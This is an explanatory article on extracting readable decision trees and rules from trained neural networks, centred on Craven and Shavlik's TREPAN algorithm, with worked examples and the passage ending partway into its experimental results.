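# Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks: Craven's TREPAN and the surrogate-model explanations that followed

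## Why did researchers want to turn neural networks into rules, and how did they first try?

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules, or into a decision tree, that a person can read and that give nearly the same answers as the network. The first methods date from the late 1980s. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison presented one of the best known, TREPAN, in the 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN sends inputs to a network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree that imitates them, without looking at the network's weights. Later explanation methods such as LIME work on the same principle. They fit a simpler model, called the surrogate model, to the outputs of an opaque one, called the target model, and use the surrogate to explain the target.

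The networks researchers wanted to turn into rules were mostly feed-forward networks, tiny by later standards, with units arranged in layers. The input units hold the features of a case, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds the products to its own constant (the bias, or threshold term), and passes the total through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range, often 0 to 1. The last layer gives the class, and any layers between it and the input are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time until the outputs come close to the known answers on a set of examples.

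A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an invented tree for heart disease. The first node tests the resting ECG, nodes further down test the patient's sex or whether cholesterol exceeds 200, and every path ends in a leaf marked "disease" or "okay". A reader can easily trace how the tree classifies a patient, but can't do the same with a network. A typical network had hundreds or thousands of weights, and the effect of one feature could depend on the values of several others. The hidden units are little help, because a concept that is meaningful to a doctor tends to be spread over many of them, while each unit helps represent several concepts.

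Researchers had reason to use networks instead of trees because networks often predicted better. On a data set of 303 heart patients, Craven and Shavlik found that networks classified 84.5% of unseen cases correctly, against 71.0% for C4.5, a standard tree-learning program. Networks also did better at recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (90.6% against 84.4%), at finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins (94.1% against 90.3%), and at predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (92.2% against 89.2%). These tasks are not a fair sample of all problems. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, which reports on three of these four tasks and two others, Craven and Shavlik say they picked the tasks because networks did better on them. That choice was reasonable, since extraction is useful only when the network is worth keeping.

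Craven lists several reasons for wanting to understand a model. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic system wants to know how the system arrives at its results. A biologist may care less about the predictions than about the regularity in the DNA that makes them possible. Other users want grounds for a single decision, hints for choosing better input features, or a way to correct rules that experts wrote earlier. People were already complaining that trained networks were "black boxes". Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared such a network to Fermat's note about his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery but did not include it.

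Craven therefore set four requirements for any extraction method. Experts in the field must be able to understand the result (comprehensibility), and it must model the network accurately (fidelity). The method must handle networks with many inputs, units and weights (scalability), and it must not require a special training procedure or network design (generality).

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the network give the same class. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true class. When the network misclassifies an input, a surrogate that copies the mistake gains fidelity but loses accuracy. Comprehensibility has no such formula, so Craven counted the parts of a tree instead, assuming that people find simpler descriptions easier to read, other things being equal.

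### A network small enough to translate by hand

Craven explains the task with a network that has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, and a single output unit. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the threshold term is −9. The unit switches on, which means that the network assigns the case to class y, when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

Five yes/no inputs allow only 32 cases, so a finite list of rules can describe this network exactly. The interesting rules are the most general ones.

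Start with x1. If it is off, the others can contribute at most 4 + 4 = 8, which falls short of 9, so every rule for y has to include x1. With x1 on, the total still needs more than 3. Either x2 or x3 supplies 4, which would be enough if x5 could not take 4 away again. There are two ways to guard against that: have x5 off, or have both x2 and x3 on, which leaves 6 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 10 even in the worst case. That gives three rules:

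- y if x1 and x2 and x3
- y if x1 and x2 and not x5
- y if x1 and x3 and not x5

The input x4 has weight zero and appears nowhere.

The middle rule requires x1 and x2 to be on and x5 to be off, which gives a total of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The two free inputs, x3 and x4, can only add between 0 and 4, so the total stays above zero and the unit stays on whatever their values. (The thesis prints 6 as the upper limit, but with these weights it is 4, the figure in Craven and Shavlik's later article.) Every condition in the rule is necessary. Without "not x5", for instance, the total ranges from −3 to 5, and the network assigns some of the cases to the other class.

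All three rules contain x1 together with two conditions out of the same three. An m-of-n test captures this directly: it holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold. The whole network then comes down to one line:

y if x1 and 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}.

We can confirm this with algebra. With x1 on, the unit needs 4·(x2 + x3 − x5) > 3, and since the inputs are whole numbers, this means x2 + x3 − x5 ≥ 1. Writing "not x5" as 1 − x5 and adding 1 to both sides gives x2 + x3 + (not x5) ≥ 2. A unit that adds up equally weighted evidence and compares the sum with a threshold is an m-of-n test, so the form suits networks well. It is also much more compact than rules that join their conditions with "and", since a single 5-of-10 test would take 252 of those rules.

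### Searching for rules

This kind of arithmetic can't extract rules from a network with hidden layers. Many early methods therefore searched through candidate rules, tested each against the network, and kept those that held. This search has to continue until it has found all or most of the maximally general rules, rather than stopping at its first success as an ordinary search can.

The problem is the number of candidate rules. Each feature can appear in a rule as it is, appear negated, or be left out, so n yes/no features allow 3^n conjunctions (rules whose conditions are joined by "and"). That is 243 conjunctions for five features and about 14 million for fifteen. One of the DNA tasks in Craven's thesis has 64 features, and 64 yes/no features would allow about 3.4 × 10^30.

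In 1988, Saito and Nakano, working on a medical diagnosis system, limited the search by capping the number of conditions in a rule and considering only combinations of conditions that occurred together in the training examples. With a cap of k, the number of candidates is the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i)·2^i, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of n. For 64 features and a cap of three, this is 341,505, which a computer can manage. For a cap of ten, it is about 170 trillion. Some networks have no valid short rules, so a search with a low cap finds nothing in them.

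To test a candidate rule, they switched on the inputs that the rule lists as on, switched off all the rest, and noted the class. Then they also switched on the inputs that the rule negates. If the class was y the first time but not the second, they accepted the rule. Because this test checks only one of the cases that the rule covers, it can accept false rules. In Craven's example, y depends on x1 being on and x2, x3 and x4 all being off, but the cap allows only two negations, so the procedure may accept a rule that omits x4.

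Gallant's method, which Craven cites from 1993, closed that gap with intervals. It fixes the inputs that the rule mentions and lets every other input take any permitted value. It then calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer can reach, and carries these ranges forward to the output. If even the least favourable end of the output range means y, the rule holds for every case it covers. This extends the check from the five-input example, where the total stayed between 1 and 5, to several layers.

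Gallant's test never accepts a false rule, but it rejects some true ones because it treats units beyond the first hidden layer as independent. Suppose one hidden unit is on exactly when x3 is on, and another exactly when x3 is off, so one of the two is always on. The interval calculation gives each unit the full range from 0 to 1, which includes the case where both are off. A rule that is valid only because one of them is always on will therefore fail the test, and the method will return narrower rules than the network justifies.

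Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* developed the idea into validity interval analysis, which proves a rule by contradiction. To prove "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", Thrun assumes that the input lies in the box but the output falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints, then tightens the permitted range of each unit, forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. If the ranges contradict one another, no state of the network fits the assumption, so the rule must be true. The backward pass lets the method confirm rules that Gallant's test misses. But because it still handles one layer of weights at a time, it can also fail to confirm rules that are true.

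Thrun tried it on a network that modelled a five-jointed robot arm standing on a table. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. Starting from one safe position, the method discarded eight of the ten bounds on the joint angles, leaving a rule that needs only the second angle below about 90.5 degrees and the third below about 27.3. That rule covers 17.1% of all positions. On average, the first ten rules together covered 30.2% of the space, the first thousand 61.6%, and ten thousand only 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and no finite number of box-shaped rules can fill the space beside a curve. Every rule is provably correct, but ten thousand are too many for a person to read. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that a technique for turning arbitrary networks into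 compact and accurate rules would ever exist.

### Taking the network apart

Decompositional extraction avoids the search over the whole network. It describes each hidden and output unit separately, in terms of the units that feed into it, and then combines the descriptions. (Craven calls these methods "local", a word that later explanation research uses for something else.)

Assuming that every unit acts as a switch, either on (close to 1) or off (close to 0), makes this workable. Each unit then resembles the five-input example, and the signs of its weights rule out many candidate rules. An input with a positive weight can only raise the total, so a rule for "on" never needs its negation, and an input with a negative weight matters only when it is off. Each input therefore has one possible form, which a rule either includes or omits, leaving 2^n candidates instead of 3^n, or 32 instead of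 243 for five inputs. The sizes of the weights narrow the search further. In the example, x1 has the largest weight and cannot switch the unit on alone, so there is no need to try any other input alone. Fu published a method of this kind in 1991. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so Fu had to limit the length of the rules, as Saito and Nakano had done.

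Towell and Shavlik programmed such a search, called SUBSET, as a baseline for a better method. They worked with knowledge-based networks, whose initial layout and weights come from rules written by experts. Training in effect corrects these rules, and extraction recovers the corrected version. On each of their two molecular biology problems, SUBSET returned about 300 rules, even with a limit on the number of rules per unit. They noticed that the rules were highly repetitive. In one small example, four separate rules could be combined into "3 of {B, C, D, not E}".

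That observation led to their method, MofN. It rests on the idea that single links into a unit hardly matter and that groups of links with similar weights do. The procedure runs as follows:

1. For every hidden and output unit, merge links with similar weights into clusters, until no two clusters lie closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its cluster.
3. Drop the clusters that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, or that never do so for any training example.
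4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, since the averaging has shifted the points at which the units switch.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Simplify the rules, where possible into plain m-of-n form.

In the five-input network, the two weights of 4 would immediately form one cluster, and the input with weight zero would drop out.

Towell and Shavlik reported that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. According to the abstract of Towell's 1991 thesis, in the publication list of the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group, the rules often classified new examples better than the network they came from. This is very useful to someone who wants good rules about DNA, but it is a slight problem for someone who wants to understand the network, because rules that are more accurate than the network must disagree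 with it somewhere.

Towell and Shavlik considered the on/off assumption mild, since a small change to the squeezing function makes units behave almost like switches. They also had to assume that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly intact, so that the labels from the experts' rules still apply. This was usually true in the networks they examined, but those networks had been built from rules. Craven thought that hidden units in ordinary networks often use the values between 0 and 1, and that a large group of units may jointly represent a few features, so that a rule for any one unit means little. Unit-by-unit descriptions also get longer as the network gets bigger, even if the function it computes is no more complicated.

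Another approach was to change the training. In *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1993) extended the m-of-n method to ordinary networks by adding a term to the training objective that encourages the weights to form clusters. The extracted rules generalised better than those from C4.5. But a network trained to be easy to translate may have learned something different from the one people wanted to understand. Craven later made this objection to all special training methods, including his own, because they leave open the question of how to read the model that predicts best.

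By the mid-1990s, no method met all four demands. Craven observed that the most general methods tended to scale worst. Thrun's analysis worked on almost any network but produced too many narrow rules, while the fastest m-of-n methods needed units that acted like on/off switches and features with few possible values.

### From testing rules to asking for examples

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem, in which a learning algorithm produces rules to describe the function the network computes. An ordinary learning algorithm has a fixed set of labelled examples, because someone has to find out the true class of each new one. In extraction, the correct label is by definition the network's output, so the algorithm can get labels for as many inputs as it needs, including ones it constructs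 itself, by running the network on each. The network serves as what learning theorists call an oracle. The 1994 algorithms produced both conjunctive and m-of-n rules, and were more efficient than conventional search in the experiments.

They still relied on subset queries, which are demanding to answer. A subset query is a question about whether every input in a given region of the input space belongs to a given class. For the five-input network, one such query would be whether all cases with x1 and x2 on and x5 off belong to y. The answer is yes, which settles four cases at once. But answering a subset query is the same as testing a rule. For a single unit, this takes only a little addition. For a network with hidden layers, it takes something like validity interval analysis, which requires repeated linear programming and tends to confirm only narrow rules. Thrun mentioned the 1994 algorithm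 as a more efficient search to combine with his own test.

A membership query requires much less of the classifier, only the class of one complete input. With x1 and x2 on and the rest off, the total is 1 and the class is y. Any classifier can answer such a query by classifying the input as usual. For TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik switched to membership queries because they are simpler, take less computation to answer, and work with almost any learned model, and because the available ways of answering subset queries might verify only overly specific rules. They also replaced lists of rules with decision trees. A tree assigns a class to every possible input, whereas the inputs that a list of rules leaves uncovered become harder to find as the list grows.

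The change made TREPAN a black-box, or "pedagogical", extraction method, meaning that it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. This makes it general almost by definition, but it can no longer prove how the network behaves across a whole region of inputs, as a yes to a subset query does, because even a thousand membership queries leave some inputs untested. The resulting tree is therefore an estimate. Its fidelity to the network has to be measured on fresh cases and depends a good deal on which inputs the algorithm queries.

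## How does TREPAN build a tree from a trained network?

TREPAN grows a decision tree from the top down, much as C4.5 does, but it takes every class label from the network and makes up new cases whenever it runs short. The name stands for "trees parroting networks", although Craven chose it mainly for its metaphorical sense (a trepan is a surgical saw for cutting into the skull). In outline, the version in his thesis works as follows:

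1. Run the network on every training example and replace the recorded class with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf, labelled with the network's most common answer.
3. Pick the leaf that accounts for the largest share of the disagreements between tree and network.
4. Choose a test for it, which turns the leaf into an internal node with two branches.
5. At the end of each branch, gather the training examples that get that far, and add new cases with the network's answers as labels until there are enough.
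6. Label each new leaf with the most common answer among its cases. Close it to further splitting if the network almost certainly gives one class to everything that reaches it.
7. Go back to step 3 until no open leaf remains or the tree reaches its size limit, then prune.

After the relabelling, the true classes play no further part, because the tree is meant to copy the network's mistakes too.

### Where the new cases come from

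None of this is necessary for a small enough problem, because one could run the network on every possible input and give the inputs and outputs to an ordinary tree-learning program. The five-input network from the previous section has only 32 possible inputs. But the promoter task has 57 positions, each holding one of four DNA letters, which makes about 2 × 10^34 possible inputs, and a single real-valued feature makes the number infinite.

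Using only the training examples has another drawback, which is that fewer of them reach each node as the tree gets deeper. In Craven's heart-disease experiments, about 273 patients were available for training at a time. After four even splits, only 17 would reach each node, and a test chosen from so few may well reflect chance. TREPAN avoids this by setting a minimum sample for every node. If too few training examples reach a node, it adds query instances, which are artificial inputs labeled by the network. With the thesis's minimum of 10,000, the root of a heart-disease tree needs more than 9,700 artificial patients, while the root of a tree for protein-coding DNA needs none because the training set is larger than the minimum. The user has to choose this minimum. TREPAC, a more recent algorithm introduced in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), instead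 uses learning theory to determine the amount of data and the size of the tree.

One option is to draw the artificial inputs uniformly, so that every possible input is equally likely. Craven considers this reasonable for someone who wants the tree to be equally faithful to the network everywhere. But he expected many networks to be too complicated for any small tree to match everywhere, so he preferred to use the available nodes where real cases are likely to occur. The best source of inputs would be real cases without labels, since the network supplies the labels. Such cases are often plentiful. For example, biologists have far more DNA sequence than they have characterised, and a robot can easily record its sensor readings.

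By default, though, TREPAN relies on an instance model, an estimate of how the inputs are distributed. It estimates each feature separately. For a feature with a few possible values, it uses their frequencies in the training set, so if 30% of the patients are women, about 30% of the artificial patients will be women too. For a real-valued feature, it uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each observed value and averages the curves:

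f(x) = (1/m) · Σ_j [1 / (σ√(2π))] · exp(−(x − μ_j)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/√m.

Here m is the number of training examples and μ_j is the feature's value in example j. (The thesis prints the exponent as −((x − μ_j)/2σ)², which must be a slip, since the area under the curve would then be about 1.41 instead of 1.) A value can be drawn from this estimate by picking a training example at random and adding Gaussian noise to its value. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000, so the estimate follows the data more closely as the data grow. Because this width ignores the feature's units, the formula makes sense only for features on similar scales. A standard deviation of 0.1 is a noticeable blur on a scale from 0 to 1 but negligible for a cholesterol level of 200.

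Treating the features separately can produce impossible combinations. If 30% of the patients are women and 2% are pregnant, the model will generate some pregnant men, and the tree will partly describe how the network classifies them. TREPAN partly corrects this by re-estimating the distributions further down the tree, using only the training examples that reach a given node. Below a test for sex, for example, the frequencies on the male branch come only from men, so the model no longer generates pregnant men there.

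These local models rest on fewer examples, so TREPAN adopts a new one only if the data at the node differ significantly from those at the nearest ancestor with its own model. It compares one feature at a time, skipping those that tests higher in the tree have already restricted, and a significant difference in any one feature is enough. It uses a chi-squared test for discrete features and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for real-valued ones. Because more tests mean more chances of a false positive, TREPAN divides the overall significance level, 0.10 in the thesis, by the number of tests. With 64 features, each test needs a p-value below about 0.0016. When few examples reach a node, a difference is rarely significant, so the node usually keeps the model from above. In Craven's own experiments, this procedure made almost no difference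 to fidelity.

### Drawing a case that reaches a given node

A new case is useful at a node only if it would reach that node, so it has to give the right result on every test along the path from the root. This is easy to ensure for single-feature tests. If the path requires x1 > 0.4, TREPAN draws x1 from the part of its distribution above 0.4.

An m-of-n test is harder to handle because a case can pass it in several ways. TREPAN picks one of the listed conditions at random, favoring more likely ones, and makes it a fixed requirement. It repeats this until m conditions hold, then draws the remaining values freely. For the branch where the test fails, it does the same with the opposites of the conditions and needs n − m + 1 of them. For example, a 2-of-3 test fails once two of its conditions are false.

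Craven illustrates this with two features. Without any tests, x1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and x2 is true half the time. To reach the node, a case must have x1 above 0.4, and must also have x1 below 0.6 or x2 true. Once x1 is above 0.4, the chance that it is below 0.6 is 1/3, and the chance that x2 is true is 1/2. The ratio of these chances is 2 to 3, so TREPAN requires x1 to be below 0.6 in two fifths of its draws and x2 to be true in the other three fifths.

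Craven's own example shows that this procedure does not quite draw from the joint distribution of the features given that the tests hold, although he says it does. TREPAN requires x2 to be true in three fifths of its draws, and x2 is also true in half of the rest, which makes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. The correct share is lower. Among all cases with x1 above 0.4, half have x2 true, and all of these pass the second test. A third of the cases fail it, because x1 is at least 0.6 and x2 is false, so the correct share is (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. The error is larger for cases that meet both conditions (x1 below 0.6 and x2 true), which make up 40% of TREPAN's draws and should make up 25%. Drawing x1 and x2 freely and keeping only the cases that pass the second test would give the exact proportions, but it would discard a third of the draws here, and nearly all of them at a node that few cases reach.

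If m-of-n tests on the same path shared features, they could also contradict one another, and finding a case that satisfies them all would be a satisfiability problem, for which no known algorithm is always fast. TREPAN therefore never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path. Craven adds that this makes the tree easier to read, since the reader doesn't have to work out how overlapping tests interact.

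### Choosing the test

With its sample complete, a node needs a test that separates the network's classes as well as possible. TREPAN measures this by information gain. The information needed to identify the class of a case in a set S is

info(S) = −Σ_j p_j · log2(p_j),

where p_j is the share of S that belongs to class j. With two equally common classes this is 1 bit, and with a single class it is 0. A test divides S into subsets S_1, S_2 and so on, and its gain is the average reduction:

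gain = info(S) − Σ_i (|S_i| / |S|) · info(S_i).

TREPAN begins with tests that each have one condition. For a feature with several values, it creates one yes/no test per value, such as "colour = red". For a real-valued feature, each test compares the value with a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training examples. TREPAN uses only neighbours with different classes, because Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the threshold with the highest gain always falls between two such examples.

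TREPAN starts from the best of these tests and searches for an m-of-n test. Murphy and Pazzani had already used m-of-n tests in decision trees in *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms* (1991), and TREPAN's search follows the one in their program, ID2-of-3. A UC Irvine slide, *ID-2-of-3 (Murphy & Pazzani, 1991)*, gives an example from eye care, in which a patient passes the test by meeting at least two of three conditions: being under 15, having normal tears and having astigmatism.

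The search extends a test in two ways:

- It adds a condition and leaves m alone, so 2-of-{x1, x2} becomes 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}. The new test is easier to pass.
- It adds a condition and raises m by one, so 2-of-{x1, x2} becomes 3-of-{x1, x2, x3}. The new test is harder to pass.

Starting from a single condition A, the first operation gives "A or B" and the second gives "A and B". Neither removes a condition, but the search can indirectly undo an earlier step. Suppose it uses the first operation to add "not x3" to 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}. Exactly one of x3 and "not x3" always holds, so TREPAN detects this and shortens the test to 1-of-{x1, x2}.

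ID2-of-3 searches greedily, moving to the best extension as long as the gain increases. In the thesis, TREPAN uses a beam search of width two, which carries two tests forward at a time. Craven argues for the beam on the grounds that a greedy search might start from the wrong version of a condition. He says that if the network computes 2-of-{not x1, not x2, not x3}, a search that starts from x1 instead of "not x1" would fail to find a single test for it. But such a search can reach 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}, which divides the cases in the same way with the branches swapped, because at least two of the three features are off exactly when fewer than two are on. The same holds for every m-of-n test, since its opposite is also an m-of-n test. A beam does help when every single extension lowers the gain but two or three together would raise it.

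With a large sample and many candidate conditions, TREPAN has many chances to increase the gain slightly, which could produce long tests full of irrelevant conditions. It therefore accepts an extension only if a chi-squared test, at the 0.05 level, finds that the new test divides the cases significantly differently from the old one. If the comparison is between the numbers of cases on each branch, a shift from 50% to 51% on one branch would not be enough with 10,000 cases, but a shift to 52% would. After the search, TREPAN goes through the conditions once more in the order it added them and drops any whose removal does not reduce the gain, either keeping m the same or lowering it by one.

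### Which leaf to split next, and when to stop

Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before starting on the next. The order hardly matters to them, because they decide whether to split a node by looking at that node alone. With a limit on the size of the whole tree, the order does matter, since a node spent in one place is no longer available in another. TREPAN therefore works best-first, and always splits the leaf N with the highest value of

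f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)).

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the leaf's label matches the network's answer. The product is the share of all cases that reach this leaf and get a different answer from the network's. Summed over all the leaves, it gives the tree's total disagreement with the network. If 40% of cases reach one leaf, which matches the network on 95% of them, and 6% reach another, which matches on 60%, the scores are 0.020 and 0.024, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf first. The score is only an upper limit on the improvement, because the next test may remove none of the disagreement. In Craven's experiments, trees grown one level at a time were about as faithful as best-first trees of the same size. The practical advantage of best-first growth is that a user can stop at any number of nodes.

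TREPAN closes a leaf when it is confident that the network assigns nearly everything there to one class. "Nearly everything" means a share of at least 1 − e, where e is a small number that the user chooses. No sample can establish that the share is exactly 1, but a long enough run of identical answers makes a share below 1 − e unlikely. To find out how long the run has to be, Craven starts from a standard lower confidence limit for a proportion. If a share p̂ of n cases belongs to the class, the limit is

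[p̂ + z²/2n − z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z depends on the significance level and is 1.645 for a level of 0.05. When all n cases agree, p̂ is 1 and the square root shrinks to z/2n. The last two terms above the line are then z²/2n and −z²/2n, which cancel out. This leaves 1 / (1 + z²/n), or n / (n + z²). Setting this equal to 1 − e and solving for n gives

n = z² · (1 − e) / e.

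With e and the significance level both at 0.05, n is 2.706 × 19 = 51.4, so the leaf needs 52 agreeing cases. The formula is an approximation and is slightly too lenient at these settings. If 5% of the cases at a leaf belonged to another class, the probability of drawing 52 cases without seeing one of them would be 0.95^52, or 6.9%. It takes 59 cases to bring that probability below 5%.

If a leaf has too few cases, TREPAN draws more until it either has enough or finds one that the network classifies differently, in which case the leaf stays open. With the thesis's settings, TREPAN would rarely need to draw more, because a new leaf already has 10,000 cases when the check takes place. At the thesis's significance level of 0.01, the formula requires more than that only if e is below about 0.0005. For any larger e, one differently classified case among the 10,000 is enough to keep the leaf open.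 Craven made the check strict because he meant other criteria to control the size of the tree.

The main stopping rule is a limit on the number of internal nodes, which the user sets according to how large a tree they are willing to read. The thesis allows 31, the size of a complete tree with five levels of tests. TREPAN can also return a smaller tree from an earlier stage of growth. Each split produces a new tree, and TREPAN can measure the fidelity of every tree in this series on held-out examples and return the one with the highest fidelity.

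C4.5 instead grows too large a tree and then prunes it, because a program that stops at the first unhelpful split may miss a useful one just below. Craven accepts that early stopping carries this risk in general, but reports that TREPAN did not seem to suffer from it. He suggests that m-of-n tests are less vulnerable, presumably because one such test can replace several ordinary splits. TREPAN prunes only when all the leaves below a node have the same class. It then replaces the subtree with one leaf, which doesn't change any prediction.

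### The five-input network from start to finish

The network from the previous section assigns a case to class y if x1 is on and at least two of x2, x3 and "not x5" hold. To see how TREPAN might find this rule, we can assume that all 32 possible inputs are equally likely and calculate exact proportions instead of estimating them from a sample.

Half the inputs have x1 on, and half of those meet two or more of the other three conditions, so 8 of the 32 inputs belong to y. The initial tree is a single leaf that always answers "no". It agrees with the network on 75% of inputs, and f for this leaf is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The information needed to identify the class is

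−0.25 · log2(0.25) − 0.75 · log2(0.75) = 0.811 bits.

If the test is x1, the class is never y when x1 is off, so no uncertainty remains in that case. When x1 is on, the two classes are equally common, which leaves 1 bit. The average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the gain is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. The gain is only 0.062 for each of x2, x3 and x5, and zero for x4, so x1 is the starting point. The table gives the gain of x1 and of several longer tests, along with their gain ratio, a different score introduced below.

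| Test at the root | Inputs that pass | Gain (bits) | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 16 of 32 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 1-of-{x1, x2} | 24 of 32 | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| 2-of-{x1, x2} | 8 of 32 | 0.298 | 0.367 |
| 2-of-{x1, x2, x3} | 16 of 32 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3} | 4 of 32 | 0.294 | 0.540 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 10 of 32 | 0.586 | 0.654 |

A greedy search by information gain, like the one in ID2-of-3, stops immediately and leaves x1 as the root's only test. The best extension, 2-of-{x1, x2} or the equivalent with x3 or "not x5" in place of x2, has a gain of 0.298, which is less than the 0.311 for x1 alone.

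The new tree agrees with the network on 75% of inputs, the same as the old one. The leaf for x1 off is always right, so its score is 0. The leaf for x1 on receives half the inputs and is wrong on half of them whichever label it has, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the size limit were one node and the second leaf were labeled "no", the final pruning would reduce the tree to the single leaf it started from. A program that grew the tree only while fidelity kept rising would stop after this split.

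The next split applies to the 16 inputs with x1 on. Their classes are evenly balanced, so a perfect split would gain 1 bit. Alone, x2, x3 and x5 each gain 0.189 bits. If the search starts from x2, adding x3 raises the gain to 0.311 bits, whether the test becomes "x2 or x3" or "x2 and x3". Adding "not x5" then turns either test into 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}, which gains the full bit. Both leaves below this test are pure. The finished tree has two internal nodes, matches the network on all 32 inputs, and expresses exactly the rule derived algebraically.

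With single-feature tests, the smallest tree that does the same has six internal nodes. After x1, it might test x2. If x2 is on, a case must also satisfy x3 or "not x5", and if x2 is off, it must satisfy both. Each branch needs its own tests of x3 and x5, so the tree includes those two tests twice.

### The paper and the thesis

Craven and Shavlik describe a somewhat different program in their conference paper. It searches greedily, like ID2-of-3, but scores tests by gain ratio, C4.5's usual criterion. The gain ratio is the gain divided by the information in the split itself, −Σ q_i · log2(q_i), where q_i is the share of cases that goes down branch i. The divisor is 1 bit for an even two-way split and 0.811 bits for a split into a quarter and three quarters. Dividing by it stops tests with many outcomes from looking better than they are. In the thesis, Craven drops the gain ratio because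 TREPAN only uses tests with two outcomes. The choice still matters for such tests because the gain ratio favours uneven splits.

In the five-input network, 2-of-{x1, x2} has a gain ratio of 0.367, higher than that of x1 alone, so the greedy search continues. It moves on to 3-of-{x1, x2, x3} and stops at 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x5}, which has a gain ratio of 0.654. This test alone agrees with the network on 30 of the 32 inputs. The two exceptions have x2 and x3 on but x1 and x5 off, and a second node that tests x1 corrects them.

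The thesis version finds the same root by a different route, as long as its beam really holds two different tests. The runner-up, 2-of-{x1, x2}, stays in the beam beside x1. Adding x3 to it brings the gain back to 0.311, and adding "not x5" raises it to 0.586. (Craven's pseudo-code starts with one test in the beam and lets a new one in only by replacing the worst. Read literally, it would never hold two and would stop at x1.)

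Either root leads to a perfect tree with two internal nodes. The tree that starts with x1 has four conditions in all, and its second test is easy to put into words. The other tree has five, and a reader has to combine both tests to see that x1 is necessary. But it reaches 94% fidelity after one node, compared with 75% for the first tree, so a user who wanted the smallest useful tree would prefer it.

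The two publications also differ in their settings:

| | Conference paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Score for tests | gain ratio | information gain |
| Search for m-of-n tests | greedy | beam of two, with chi-squared check |
| Feature distributions | from the whole training set | estimated again at nodes where they differ |
| Minimum sample for a split | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Significance level for closing a leaf | 0.05 | 0.01 |
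| Limit on internal nodes | 15 | 31 |

Results from the paper and the thesis therefore come from slightly different programs. A notice from the University of Wisconsin (2000) gives the download location of the source code for Unix and Windows, and refers readers to the thesis for details.

### What it costs

Most of the work at a node goes into the search for an m-of-n test. Let m now stand for the number of cases in the sample, n for the number of features and v for the largest number of values that a feature can have. An m-of-n test may contain up to n·v conditions, so trying one out on the whole sample takes on the order of m·n·v operations. At each step, the search considers up to about m·n extensions, because a real-valued feature can supply nearly as many thresholds as there are cases. It may take n·v steps before it runs out of conditions to add. Multiplying the three figures gives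 Craven's bound for expanding one node:

O(m² · n³ · v²).

Drawing the sample takes less computation than this, provided the tree is no deeper than the number of features. Without m-of-n tests, the bound for a node at depth d falls to O(d·m²·n), and sampling then takes the most computation.

In the worst case, doubling the sample quadruples the computation for a node, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by eight. This growth is steep, but much slower than the exponential growth of the older rule searches. The bound doesn't include the number of weights in the network because Craven treats the time for one query as constant. A larger network makes each query slower but doesn't change how many queries TREPAN needs. A tree of the maximum size in the thesis has 31 internal nodes and 32 leaves. With 10,000 cases at each internal node and leaf, building it takes at most 630,000 runs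 of the network, and fewer where training examples fill part of the sample.

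## How faithful and how accurate were the extracted trees?

Craven tested TREPAN on eight problems: six classification tasks, exchange-rate prediction and elevator control. The tree gave the same answer as the network on at least 89% of test cases in every problem except exchange-rate prediction, where they agreed on about 80%. The trees usually predicted better than ordinary decision trees grown from the same data, but never quite as well as the networks.

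### The six classification tasks

Four of the tasks come from the conference paper: heart disease, promoters, protein-coding DNA and votes in Congress. The thesis adds two. The NETtalk task, a reduced version of a well-known pronunciation task, is to predict the stress on the middle letter of a seven-letter window of English text, with five possible answers. The telephone task is to identify the type of fault on a local line, with three possible answers.

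For five of the tasks, Craven trained networks with one hidden layer or none, and chose the number of hidden units (up to 40) by trying several on the training data. For the telephone task, he used ensembles that each combined the predictions of 20 networks. An ensemble had 10,839 weights and biases on average, compared with 267 for a heart-disease network.

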